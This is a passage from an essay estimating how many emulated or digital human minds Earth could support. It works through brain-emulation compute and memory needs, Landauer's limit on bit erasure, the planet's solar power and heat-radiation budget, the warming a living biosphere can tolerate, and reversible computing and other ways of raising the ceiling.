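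Today's computers have far too little memory for their speed to run minds efficiently. The El Capitan supercomputer can do 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s, enough for about 1,700 minds at 10^15 FLOP/s each, but its 5.4 petabytes of fast memory would hold only two to four. Moving data between chips is also a problem. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has tripled every two years, while the speed of the links between chips has grown only 1.4-fold in the same period.

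A mature civilization could build computers with more memory and place it closer to the processors. This would take more matter but not necessarily much more energy, because keeping a bit unchanged doesn't require erasing it. Scanning a brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would produce about 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of images, roughly a million times as much data as the running mind. But the images would be needed only while making the emulation, and new digital people wouldn't need them.

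### What researchers have managed so far

By late 2025, fruit flies were the largest animals for which researchers had complete, checked wiring diagrams. The diagram of one female fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, and checking it by hand took 33 person-years. In mice, the largest densely mapped piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain, with around 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human piece has roughly the same volume, less than a millionth of a human brain, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its 16,000 or so cells.

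Simulations built on the fly's wiring do surprisingly well with very simple neurons. Shiu and colleagues used the leaky integrate-and-fire model for more than 127,000 neurons and adjusted only one number, the overall strength of the synapses. When they activated the simulated taste neurons that detect sugar, activity spread through the feeding circuit much as it does in a real fly. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the model got 91 per cent of 164 experimental predictions right across feeding and grooming. This is some of the best evidence that a model that needs little computing can capture a lot of what a brain does.

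However, those are two well-studied circuits, and the simulated neurons fired only when stimulated, whereas real ones also fire spontaneously. The model also left out the direct electrical links between neurons and most effects of chemicals such as dopamine. Even the worm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons and a wiring diagram published in 1986, has been hard to simulate. Models now reproduce some of its behaviour, but Carlsmith noted in 2020 that nobody had built one that acted like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

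Human-scale simulations mainly demonstrate computing power. Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion simplified neurons with 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 graphics chips, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time. They used brain scans to estimate how strongly different regions connect, so the individual connections didn't match any real person's. The model's activity matched real scans fairly well, with a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex, but the researchers had tuned it to such scans. It also had too few synapses, since the human neocortex alone has about 164 trillion. There is little reason to think from this experiment that such a network would have anyone's memories or thoughts.

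### Could a well-designed mind need less?

An emulation copies the brain without anyone having to understand how it works. Sandberg and Bostrom think researchers would need only a database of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours. This makes emulation more feasible but possibly wasteful, because the computer has to simulate everything in the brain, including whatever contributes nothing to thought. A program that simulates every transistor in a chip, for instance, does far more calculation than the chip itself. Someone who understood the mind as well as programmers understand software might be able to run it directly, with much less computation.

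There are good reasons to suspect that brains are wasteful. Neurons are noisy, so many of them may be doing a job that one reliable component could do. The brain also had to grow from a single cell, fit inside a skull and run on scarce food, and evolution could not start over with a better design. Partly for these reasons, Carlsmith is more convinced by arguments that the brain's tasks could be done with less computing power than his main range than by arguments that they require more.

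But nobody knows which parts could be left out. In an experiment that Carlsmith describes, Jonas and Kording used standard neuroscience methods to study a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor whose workings engineers understand completely. They could observe and alter any part of it, but the methods still failed to explain meaningfully how the chip processed information. Identifying what is superfluous in a brain would be even harder.

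A program that uses less computing might also perform every task as well as a particular person but lack something the person cares about, perhaps including consciousness. Designers would have more freedom with new digital people, who don't have to match an original. A superintelligent custodian could presumably solve the engineering problem if it has a solution, but we can only guess how much computing that would save.

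### From FLOPs to bits

The physical limits on computing apply to elementary operations on bits, so an estimate in FLOP/s must be converted to bit operations. Caleb Scharf and Olaf Witkowski suggest about 10^3 bit operations per FLOP. Carlsmith's energy ceilings imply a similar number. If 20 watts can erase 7 × 10^21 bits per second but can power only 10^19 FLOP/s with current multiplier circuits, each FLOP erases about 700 bits. His ceiling of 10^21 FLOP/s for idealised 8-bit arithmetic implies only about 7 bits per FLOP.

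The conversion varies so much because a FLOP is a fairly complicated operation. To multiply two numbers, a conventional chip passes them through many simple logic gates and discards intermediate results. More precise numbers need more gates, while a chip designed for simulating neurons might use few conventional FLOPs or none. A factor of 10^3 is reasonable for ordinary digital circuits but pessimistic for a mature technology.

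The working assumption is therefore that one human mind running at ordinary speed needs 10^15 FLOP/s, or about 10^18 bit erasures per second. At the same conversion rate, Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s becomes 10^16 to 10^20 erasures per second. A given supply of computing could support a hundred times as many people at the low end of this range as at the central figure, and a hundredth as many at the high end. Each person also needs a few petabytes of memory. These figures cover only the brain. A virtual body and surroundings would need extra computing and memory, though many people could share the same surroundings.

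## How much computing could Earth power and cool?

A mind that needs 10^18 bit erasures per second needs continuous power. Dividing Earth's power supply by the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, gives the maximum rate at which computers could erase bits, however good the engineering. This limits practically all of today's computers, which erase bits as they run. Reversible computing, which erases none, might allow more computing with the same power.

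### Why erasing a bit releases heat

Computers erase bits constantly, even when no program deletes anything. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives the example of an AND gate, a circuit whose output is 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0. A chip that keeps only the output has lost the information about which inputs it had.

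In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that this kind of loss must release heat. *Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature* (2016) explains the argument using entropy, a measure of how many different states a system might be in. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. After a reset it is certainly 0, so its entropy is zero. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Raising the entropy of surroundings at temperature T by that much takes kT ln 2 of heat. At 300 kelvin (27 °C), this is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

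A thought experiment by the physicist Leo Szilard leads to the same number. He showed that someone who knows one bit about a system, such as which half of a box a molecule is in, can use it to extract kT ln 2 of work from the surrounding heat. If erasing the bit afterwards took no work, they could run an engine forever on the room's heat alone. *Feedback traps for virtual potentials* (2016) explains that Landauer's principle rules this out, because erasing the bit takes at least as much work as knowing it provided.

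The heat is so small that nobody managed to test the principle directly for about fifty years. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, describe a memory made from a single microscopic particle in a trap with two wells, one for 0 and one for 1. To erase the bit, they changed the shape of the trap so that the particle finished in the same well wherever it had started. As they erased the bit more slowly, the average heat released fell until it levelled off at kT ln 2.

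Other groups have tried different kinds of memory. *Feedback traps for virtual potentials* measured both the work put in and the heat given off in the same erasure, where earlier tests had measured only one of them. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) used tiny magnets, which could be the basis of a practical device. *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (2026) cites tests with single atoms, superconducting circuits and micromechanical oscillators. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment in which moving electric charge through a resistor, without erasing any information, gave off well under kT ln 2 of heat. So the kT ln 2 minimum does seem to apply to erasing a bit, not to handling one in general.

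These experiments make the limit one of the best-established results in this subject. They don't show that a useful computer could run at the limit, because they came closest to it when erasing slowly, one bit at a time.

### Earth's sunlight budget

At the top of Earth's atmosphere, sunlight carries about 1,360 watts per square metre. Earth intercepts a disc of this light with an area of about 1.3 × 10^14 square metres, which gives a total of about 1.7 × 10^17 watts. Clouds, ice and bare ground reflect roughly 30 per cent of this and the air absorbs some more, which leaves about 10^17 watts at the surface. Capturing the full 1.7 × 10^17 watts would require collectors above the atmosphere.

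Not all of this energy can run a computer, because sunlight arrives with some entropy of its own and the planet has to get rid of that as well. Scharf and Witkowski (2023), in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, calculate that 90 to 95 per cent could do useful work at Earth-like temperatures. They assume for simplicity that the light comes from every direction. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, objects that this is the wrong formula for light from a small patch of sky, and uses the efficiency of an ideal heat engine instead:

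usable fraction = 1 − (temperature of the computer ÷ temperature of the Sun's surface)

At 300 kelvin this gives about 95 per cent, compared with 93 per cent from Scharf and Witkowski's formula, so the disagreement hardly matters here. A less idealised heat engine that Wright also considers would get about 77 per cent.

Ignoring these losses, 1.7 × 10^17 watts could power about 6 × 10^37 erasures per second at 300 kelvin, which is the ceiling for ordinary computing on a converted planet. Scharf and Witkowski get about 10^47 per second for the Sun's entire output. Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of that output, enough for roughly 5 × 10^37 erasures per second, which agrees with the first estimate.

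Wright finds that reusing waste heat would not let computers at the Landauer limit do more computing. In a "Matrioshka brain", an old proposal for nested shells around a star, each shell runs on the waste heat of the one inside it, but at the limit the inner shells add nothing. The number of erasures depends only on how much the entropy rises between the sunlight coming in and the heat finally leaving, and a single cold layer can use all of that rise. Recycling heat might be worthwhile for computers that use far more energy per erasure than the limit, as today's do.

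### Getting rid of the heat

A planet full of computers has to radiate away everything it takes in. An ideal radiator of area A at temperature T gives off a power of

P = AσT^4

where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. If all the power goes into erasing bits at kT ln 2 each, then

erasures per second = P ÷ (kT ln 2) = AσT^3 ÷ (k ln 2)

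The permitted rate of computing therefore grows as the cube of the temperature. Heat loss rises with the fourth power, and one of those four powers goes on the higher price of each erasure. For Earth's whole surface, 5.1 × 10^14 square metres, the numbers are:

| | 300 K (27 °C) | 1,000 K (727 °C) |
|---|---|---|
| Heat radiated per square metre | 460 W | 57,000 W |
| Heat radiated by the planet | 2.3 × 10^17 W | 2.9 × 10^19 W |
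| Least heat per erasure | 2.9 × 10^-21 J | 9.6 × 10^-21 J |
| Erasures per joule | 3.5 × 10^20 | 1.0 × 10^20 |
| Erasures per second | 8 × 10^37 | 3 × 10^39 |

The hotter planet computes 37 times as much per second but uses 123 times as much power, so it gets less than a third as much computing from each joule. If energy is plentiful and the planet's surface area is the limit, it makes sense to run the computers as hot as the hardware can stand, but if energy is the limit, it makes sense to run them cold.

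If sunlight is the only source of power, the energy supply limits computing more than cooling does. Covered in bare radiators at 300 kelvin, Earth could radiate 2.3 × 10^17 watts, more than the 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight it intercepts. If it absorbed all that sunlight, it would settle at about 278 kelvin, or 5 °C. Keeping the radiators at 1,000 kelvin would take about 170 times as much power as Earth receives from the Sun, so people would have to burn nuclear fuel or beam in energy from space.

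Distance from the Sun involves the same trade-off. Scharf and Witkowski calculate that, if heat were no problem for its machinery, a planet could do the most light-driven computing at 1.25 solar radii from the centre of the Sun. It would be at about 3,670 kelvin there, but the extra light would more than make up for the extra energy each operation needs at that temperature. Silicon, however, melts at about 1,680 kelvin, and even 1,000 kelvin is far too hot for present chips.

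Wright (2020) notes that colder computers can do more operations with a given amount of energy, but refrigerating them doesn't help. Suppose a computer runs at 150 kelvin on a planet whose surface is at 300 kelvin. Erasing a bit takes half as much energy as it would at 300 kelvin, but an ideal refrigerator uses the same amount again to move that heat to the warmer surface, so the total is the same as without refrigeration. The radiating surface has to be colder, and a colder surface needs much more area to radiate the same power. By Wright's scaling, doubling the computing done with the same sunlight takes 16 times the area.

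The formulas above treat radiated heat like heat that flows into a large tank of water. Wright's later paper points out that thermal radiation carries away 4/3 as much entropy as this, because radiation also exerts pressure. Every erasure creates a fixed amount of entropy, so a radiator at a given temperature can in principle support a third more erasures. His 2020 paper left this factor out of the computing rate, and the later one lists the omission as an error.

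With the correction, and after subtracting the 5 per cent of sunlight that can't do work, the ceiling for a sunlit Earth at 300 kelvin rises from 6 × 10^37 to nearly 8 × 10^37 erasures per second. The rate still grows as T^3. Real machines probably couldn't reach this higher rate. A computer whose parts are all at 300 kelvin still needs the full kT ln 2 of energy for each erasure, and the extra entropy appears only when the heat leaves as radiation. To benefit, some of the computing would have to release its heat at an effectively lower temperature than the rest. Since these are order-of-magnitude estimates, the uncorrected figure of 6 × 10^37 is good enough.

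### How far present chips are from the limit

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses Nvidia's H100, then one of the leading AI chips, as its benchmark. With 16-bit numbers, the H100 does about 10^15 FLOP/s on 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. The energy efficiency of such chips had been doubling about every 2.7 years. If that continued, the best chips of 2026 would be roughly twice as efficient, which makes little difference to what follows.

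The conversion used so far, 10^3 erasures per FLOP, comes from Scharf and Witkowski, who assume that an operation on 32-bit numbers takes about 32 × 32 single-bit steps. A computer at the Landauer limit and 300 kelvin would then do 3.5 × 10^17 FLOP per joule, about 250,000 times as many as the H100. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, it does 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, about 36 times as many as the H100.

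Most of the waste comes from moving electric charge. According to the figures Ho and colleagues collect, switching a single logic gate takes at least 10^-16 joules in present chips, about 35,000 times the Landauer minimum for erasing one bit. Sending a bit across a chip takes 6 × 10^-13 joules. Fetching one from main memory takes about 5 × 10^-12 joules, nearly two billion times the Landauer minimum. Memory fetches would use especially large amounts of energy in a brain emulation, because it has petabytes of memory and must read a lot of it.

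Ho and colleagues estimate how much better chips of this kind could get by adding the least energy needed to switch the transistors to the least needed to charge the wires between them. For the transistors, they multiply the energy per switch by the number of switches per operation. Storing a bit reliably takes more energy than the Landauer limit, because random thermal motion would otherwise flip it, and present designs lose this energy as heat each time a transistor switches. They put the energy per switch between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules, or about 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit. An operation on 4-bit numbers takes somewhere between 30 switches, for a nearly perfect circuit, and 3,000, when the circuits that control the calculation are included.

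The energy the wires use depends on their length and the square of the voltage. The most optimistic assumptions here are that transistors shrink to 2.5 nanometres across, the wires shorten in proportion, and the voltage falls from about 0.7 volts to 0.1. Ho and colleagues think complex circuits would make too many errors if the voltage fell much further.

Combining the ranges gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. The energy for a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so this corresponds to about 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule at the H100's 16 bits. Conventional chips would therefore stop improving after about another 200-fold gain, with an uncertainty of about a factor of five either way. At that point they would be about six times as efficient as the brain is assumed to be, but still about a thousand times less efficient than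 the Landauer limit allows. If efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, chips would stop improving in the mid-2040s.

*Energy-Efficient Algorithms* extrapolated the same trend more simply. Processor efficiency had doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, and if this continued it would reach Landauer's limit within 15 to 60 years. The estimate by Ho and colleagues suggests that transistors and wires will limit efficiency before it gets that far.

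But this estimate covers only one technology. It excludes optical connections, chips that calculate inside their own memory, engineered materials such as carbon nanotubes, and designs that recover the energy stored in each transistor. A superintelligent AI would be unlikely to rule these out. That leaves a thousandfold gap between what conventional chips could probably do and what physics permits for computing that erases bits, and a mature civilization would land somewhere within it. The need for reliability and speed probably keeps any ordinary computer's energy use at least ten times above the Landauer limit, judging by the most optimistic figure for energy per switch.

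### How much heat a living Earth can bear

The ceiling of 6 × 10^37 assumes that computers use all the sunlight Earth receives, leaving none for plants. If the biosphere remains, heat limits computing well before sunlight does.

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, treat the Earth as a simple balance. The sunlight it absorbs plus the heat that technology adds must equal the heat it radiates. Averaged over day and night and over the whole globe, the absorbed sunlight comes to 238 watts per square metre, and the average surface temperature is 288 kelvin. If technology adds Q watts per square metre, the balance gives

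new temperature = 288 K × (1 + Q ÷ 238)^(1/4)

For small amounts of heat, this means about 0.3 °C of warming for each extra watt per square metre.

Humanity's present energy use is about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, which is negligible beside the 2.7 watts per square metre from the greenhouse gases people have added to the air. If computers released 10^15 watts of heat, about fifty times humanity's present energy use, that would average 2 watts per square metre over the whole Earth, or nearly three-quarters of the present greenhouse effect from human activity. This would warm the planet by 0.6 °C, according to the formula.

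The true warming would probably be higher, because the formula leaves out effects that amplify it. For example, a warmer atmosphere holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Balbi and Lingam compared the formula with climate simulations of the waste heat expected in 2100 over the United States and western Europe. The formula gave 0.36 °C of warming, and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. If the same ratio held for 10^15 watts, the warming would be 0.7 to 0.9 °C.

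They also collect estimates of how much warming would be disastrous. Solving their balance for the heat that would cause each amount of warming gives:

| Warming | What could happen | Added heat | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | Species collapse worldwide, if the warming is fast | 20 W/m² | 10^16 W |
| 12 °C | Large regions become too hot for humans and most other mammals | 42 W/m² | 2 × 10^16 W |
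| 42 °C | Water vapour rises high enough for the oceans to escape gradually into space | 170 W/m² | 9 × 10^16 W |
| 85 °C | The average surface reaches the boiling point of water | 430 W/m² | 2 × 10^17 W |

The 6-degree threshold comes from ecological models by Strona and Bradshaw, in which species that can survive the heat still die out because they depend on species that can't. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) uses the last threshold as a hard limit on growth, but the biosphere would die long before Earth reached it. The lower rows are rough because such a simple formula can't be trusted for a planet so different from today's Earth.

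A power use of 10^15 watts is about a tenth of the level that might cause a mass extinction. The biosphere could probably tolerate it, although it would nearly double the global warming that people already worry about. Even without digital minds, humanity would reach 10^15 watts in roughly two centuries if energy use kept growing by about 2 per cent a year, as it has since the industrial revolution.

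A capable custodian could raise the limit by removing the greenhouse gases that people have added, which would let the planet shed another 1.4 × 10^15 watts with no net warming. It could also put shades in space, one of several countermeasures Balbi and Lingam mention. Blocking slightly less than 1 per cent of the sunlight would cancel the heat from 10^15 watts of computing. Blocking 10 per cent would cancel about 10^16 watts, roughly what Marchetti's trillion people would have released, but plants everywhere would get a tenth less light.

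### Where the power comes from

How much heat computers add to the Earth depends on the source of their energy as well as the amount. Fusion reactors add heat to the Earth's surface by releasing energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Power beamed from space also adds heat, because it comes from sunlight that would have missed the planet. Solar panels on the ground can run computers on sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. The computers turn the electricity back into heat, so the planet ends up about as warm as before.

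Solar collectors on Earth add heat to the planet only by absorbing light that it would have reflected. Of every 100 units of sunlight that fall on an average part of the planet, about 30 are normally reflected into space and 70 become heat. A perfectly black collector absorbs all 100, so it adds 30 units of heat. If it is also perfectly efficient, it provides 100 units of power. Balbi and Lingam therefore find that solar power can add as little as 30 per cent of the heat added by the same amount of power from nuclear fuel.

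They call this a lower bound. Today's panels add more heat than an ideal reactor, which would add one unit for each unit of electricity. For every 100 units of sunlight, a black panel that is 20 per cent efficient provides 20 units of electricity and adds 30 units of heat, or 1.5 units of heat per unit of electricity. That is still less than the 2.5 units added by a fusion plant that turns 40 per cent of its heat into electricity. Panels add more heat on a bright desert, which would have reflected much of the light, than on the dark ocean, which would have absorbed most of it anyway. Clouds reflect much of the sunlight that Earth sends back to space, and panels on the ground can't capture that light.

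If mature collectors came close to the ideal, people could draw about 3 × 10^15 watts from sunlight for the same 2 watts per square metre of new heat. Even 10^15 watts would require about 10 million square kilometres of collectors at 50 per cent efficiency, slightly more than the area of the Sahara. The computers would also have to be spread out. If they occupied 1 per cent of the Earth's surface, they would give off nearly 200 watts per square metre there, as much as the average sunlight at ground level. Spreading them over the open ocean would probably be less harmful to other living things.

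Covering the whole planet with perfect solar collectors would end the biosphere even if plants could live without light, because absorbing all the sunlight under the present atmosphere would raise the average surface temperature to about 42 °C.

A figure of 10^15 watts is a reasonable allowance for computing on a living Earth, and 10^16 might be possible with shades. At 300 kelvin and the Landauer limit, 10^15 watts pays for 3.5 × 10^35 erasures per second, about 170 times fewer than all the sunlight would. Hardware makes a much bigger difference than this:

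| Hardware | FLOP per joule | FLOP/s on 10^15 W (biosphere kept) | FLOP/s on 1.7 × 10^17 W (planet converted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.4 × 10^12 | 1.4 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^29 |
| Best conventional chips | 2.9 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^29 | 5 × 10^31 |
| Landauer limit at 10^3 erasures per FLOP | 3.5 × 10^17 | 3.5 × 10^32 | 6 × 10^34 |

A living Earth with the best conventional chips could do slightly more computing than a planet that used all its sunlight to run H100s. With computers near the Landauer limit, a living Earth would do about seven times as much as a planet that used all its sunlight to run the best conventional chips. Anyone who wanted more digital minds would therefore have good reason to improve the computers before diverting sunlight from forests.

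## Could reversible computing or Earth's own matter raise the ceiling?

The ceiling of 6 × 10^37 per second on a converted planet applies only to erasing bits, so reversible computing might get past it. Earth's matter might also raise the ceiling, since people could burn it as fuel or rebuild it into collectors that catch more sunlight.

### Computing without erasing

A Toffoli gate can compute the AND of two bits without losing the inputs. It takes three bits, passes two through unchanged, and flips the third only if the other two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the other two. Applying the gate again restores all three original bits, so no information is lost. Engineers could build any computation from such gates.

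By itself this only postpones the problem. The program fills the memory with intermediate results, and clearing them would release as much heat as ordinary computing. In 1973 the IBM physicist Charles Bennett showed how a computer could get rid of them without erasing anything:

1. It runs the program forwards and keeps every intermediate result.
2. It copies the answer into blank memory. This loses no information, because the blank memory held only zeros.
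3. It runs the program backwards. Each step undoes itself, and the memory that held the intermediate results returns to zeros.

The computer now has the original input, the answer and clean memory. It has done every step twice.

A mind never stops with an answer, but the computer could treat the mind's state at the end of each second as the answer for that second. After running backwards, the computer holds the mind's states at the start and end of the second. It then has to erase the earlier one, because people forget things and the later state doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct the earlier. A state of one or two petabytes is about 10^16 bits, so the computer would erase 10^16 bits a second instead of 10^18.

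Working in stretches of a minute would save a factor of 6,000, but storing a minute of intermediate results would take 6,000 times as much memory as the mind itself. Bennett later found that a computer can use much less memory if it divides a long calculation into nested stretches and repeats some of the steps. Both methods run the mind backwards as well as forwards, and whether the backward run involves any experience is a separate question.

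No software can eliminate every erasure. New information from the outside world takes up memory, and once the memory is full, the computer must erase something to make room. A human mind would need relatively few of these erasures. The eyes send the brain roughly 10^7 bits per second, a hundred-billionth of the 10^18 erasures per second in the working assumption.

Errors could matter more. Wright points out that even a reversible computer must correct its errors, and that this creates at least k ln 2 of entropy per bit. If one operation in a million fails, recording which one takes about 20 bits, which the computer must eventually erase. That amounts to one erased bit for every 50,000 operations. Present chips make far fewer errors, but partly because they use so much energy on each bit.

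### Slower gates, and more of them

A computer that erases nothing still wastes energy through electrical resistance. An ordinary chip switches a wire to its full voltage abruptly, which wastes about as much energy as it stores in the wire. A reversible chip would raise the voltage gradually and later recover most of the stored energy. If charging the wire takes much longer than RC, the waste is roughly

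heat per operation = CV^2 × (RC ÷ t)

where C is the wire's capacitance (the charge it holds per volt), V the voltage, R the resistance and t the charging time. Taking twice as long halves the heat from each operation. The gate also does half as many operations per second, so it uses only a quarter of the power.

The same power supply could therefore run four times as many gates at half the speed, and together they would do twice as much computing. If the power is fixed, total computing grows as the square root of the number of gates, so extra matter can substitute for extra energy, but inefficiently.

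A human mind could run at ordinary speed on fairly slow gates, provided enough of them worked in parallel. If each 0.1-millisecond update of a neuron needs a few hundred gates to switch one after another, each gate has to switch a few million times a second, about a thousandth as often as in today's processors. But transistors leak current even when idle, so below some speed they lose more energy through leakage than they save by switching more slowly.

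Hardware that recovers energy exists, but the measured gains are small. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing reported results from a test chip called Ice River, which uses a resonator, an electrical counterpart of a pendulum, to move charge into the circuits and back out. By the company's own measurements, recovery reduced the test circuits' energy use by less than a factor of two. The company projects a 4,000-fold improvement over conventional chips in 10 to 15 years, but even a chip that met this target would be far from beating the Landauer limit.

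Bradbury (1999) describes the main disadvantage of reversible computers in a mailing-list post, *Reversible computing & MBrains*. To produce less heat, they either take time to undo calculations or use extra circuits, which make the chips larger and the signals slower. But fast computers are hard to cool when packed closely together. Bradbury quotes Eric Drexler's book *Nanosystems*, which describes computers made of tiny moving rods. At a billion cycles per second, they would give off about 10^12 watts per cubic metre, which Drexler says is more than any possible cooling system could remove.

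Each square metre of Earth's surface can radiate 460 watts at 300 kelvin, enough to cool a layer of Drexler's machinery half a nanometre thick, or about two atoms. If all the machinery's heat came from losses that fall with speed, running it a thousand times more slowly would allow a layer half a millimetre thick, which would do a thousand times as much computing in total. At a millionth of the original speed, the layer could be 460 metres thick and do a million times as much. But each part would then move only a thousand times a second, and a human mind would probably run much more slowly on it than in a biological brain.

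In the same exchange, Wei Dai proposed separating calculation from erasure. The machine's core would never erase a bit, but would send unwanted ones to the edge of the civilization, or to black holes, to be erased. Bradbury found the black holes very interesting but thought the idea might be hard to carry out. A planet could similarly send its unwanted bits to radiators in orbit.

### The figure of 10^42 operations per second

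In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), Bostrom, citing Bradbury, estimates that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform roughly 10^42 operations per second. This is nearly 17,000 times the ceiling on erasures per second for a converted planet.

Suppose that every operation erases one bit and that the heat leaves through a surface as large as Earth's. The cooling formula, in which the permitted rate grows as the cube of the temperature, then gives

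T^3 = (10^42 × k ln 2) ÷ (Aσ)

= (10^42 × 9.57 × 10^-24) ÷ (5.1 × 10^14 × 5.67 × 10^-8)

= 3.3 × 10^11

so T is about 6,900 kelvin. The Sun's surface is about 5,800 kelvin. Allowing for the extra entropy that radiation carries away lowers the answer to 6,300 kelvin, which is still hotter than the Sun and far above the melting point of any known material. The planet would also need 6.6 × 10^22 watts, about 390,000 times the sunlight it receives.

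The figure makes much more sense for the Matrioshka brains that Bradbury had in mind, which use the entire output of a star. Dividing the Sun's 3.8 × 10^26 watts by 10^42 operations per second leaves 3.8 × 10^-16 joules per operation. That is more than 100,000 times the Landauer limit at 300 kelvin, so even quite inefficient computers could reach that speed. Bradbury (1999) estimated that if silicon production followed the trends of the time, it would yield enough microprocessors for a Matrioshka brain by 2250, using most of the silicon in Venus.

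A computer running at 300 kelvin on Earth's sunlight could perform 10^42 operations per second only if each operation released no more than 1.7 × 10^-25 joules of heat, including heat from both erasing bits and electrical resistance. Switching one gate in a present chip uses about 600 million times as much energy. Reaching 10^42 would therefore require either very advanced reversible computing or far more power and radiating surface than a planet has. Known physics permits reversible computing this good, but nobody has shown that it can be built, so 10^42 is an optimistic figure for a planet converted into a computer.

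A still larger number comes from quantum mechanics, which limits how fast a system can change from one distinguishable state to another. The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, gives the maximum as

operations per second = 2E ÷ (πħ)

where E is the computer's average energy and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. He then counts all the energy in a kilogram of matter, E = mc^2, or about 9 × 10^16 joules, and gets 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. A computer with Earth's mass could do about 3 × 10^75.

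But almost all the energy in ordinary matter is in the form of mass and does no computing. To use it, a computer would have to turn its own matter into radiation and hot plasma, and a kilogram of that in a small box would be like a nuclear explosion. If only about one electronvolt per atom were available, roughly the energy of chemical reactions, the same formula would give around 10^40 operations per second for a kilogram of silicon. Even then, if just one operation in a trillion erased a bit, the kilogram would give off about 30 megawatts of heat. Heat and errors would keep a planet full of such computers far below the quantum limit, so that limit can't be used to estimate how many minds Earth could run.

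### Earth as fuel

People could also try to exceed the sunlight budget by releasing energy stored in the planet. The most accessible large store is deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that is a good fusion fuel and makes up about one in 6,400 hydrogen atoms in seawater. The oceans hold nearly 5 × 10^16 kilograms of it. The table compares its energy with that of other stores and with the sunlight Earth would intercept over five billion years at the Sun's present brightness.

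| Source | Total energy | How long it would last at 1.7 × 10^17 W |
|---|---|---|
| All the deuterium in the oceans, fused completely | 1.7 × 10^31 J | 3 million years |
| Sunlight on Earth for five billion years | 2.7 × 10^34 J | 5 billion years |
| All the hydrogen in the oceans, fused into helium | 10^35 J | 19 billion years |
| Earth's whole mass, converted into energy | 5.4 × 10^41 J | 10^17 years |

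The deuterium adds less than a thousandth to the energy available from sunlight. A civilization that kept the biosphere and limited itself to 10^15 watts could still run on it for about 500 million years. Ordinary hydrogen holds much more energy in total, but it fuses extremely slowly even in the centre of the Sun, and fusing it all would use up the oceans.

Earth's mass contains 20 million times as much energy as the sunlight, but no one knows a practical way to release it. Matter turns entirely into energy when it meets antimatter, but Earth has no natural supply of antimatter, and making it takes at least as much energy as it gives back. Physicists expect very small black holes to turn whatever falls into them into radiation, so an advanced civilization might use one as a power station, though this is far more speculative than fusion.

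Even unlimited fuel would add little to the number of minds alive at one time if the computers stayed at 300 kelvin, because Earth's surface could radiate only about a third more power than the planet receives as sunlight. A planet at 1,000 kelvin could erase about 50 times as many bits per second as one running on sunlight at 300 kelvin, but its deuterium would last only about 18,000 years. Fuel is better for extending humanity's future after the Sun fades than for increasing the population before then.

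### Waiting for a colder universe

If erasing a bit takes less energy at a lower temperature, it might be better to save fuel until the universe is colder. Empty space is now at about 2.7 kelvin because of radiation left over from the Big Bang, and it will keep cooling as the universe expands. In their 2017 paper *That Is Not Dead Which Can Eternal Lie*, Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković calculate that a civilization that slept until the distant future could do about 10^30 times as much computing with the same resources. They suggest that aliens might be dormant for this reason, which could explain why we see none.

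Bennett, the economist Robin Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that the argument relies on an unstated and false assumption that a computer can get rid of entropy only by sending heat into the cosmic background. Entropy can go into anything that isn't yet as disordered as it could be. For example, a gas confined to half of a box gains about one bit of entropy per molecule when it spreads through the whole box, and each bit it gains allows a computer to erase one bit, whether the gas is hot or cold. The present universe is full of systems that are still far from maximum disorder, so a civilization can use them now and gains nothing by waiting. The critics accept that the background may be the only place left to put entropy in the very distant future.

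The rebuttal's physics looks right to me. Even if the proposal worked, it would do little for a humanity confined to Earth, because sunlight can't be saved for trillions of years and humanity would have to live on stored fuel. Waiting also wouldn't increase the number of people alive in the meantime.

### Earth rebuilt around the Sun

Earth's matter would be much more useful as building material than as nuclear fuel, because the Sun emits about two billion times as much light as Earth catches. Wright notes that a shell 1 centimetre thick around the Sun, at Earth's present distance, would need roughly one Earth mass, so the planet in principle contains enough matter to collect all the Sun's light. At ordinary temperatures, that light could power about 10^47 bit erasures per second without reversible computing.

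The physicist Freeman Dyson, after whom Dyson spheres are named, meant a swarm of separate objects on their own orbits. He also argued that a civilization could in principle take planets apart to build one. A solid shell would buckle. Wright also shows that the Sun's gravity would exert no net pull on the shell, so nothing would keep it centred, and a slight push could eventually send it drifting into the Sun.

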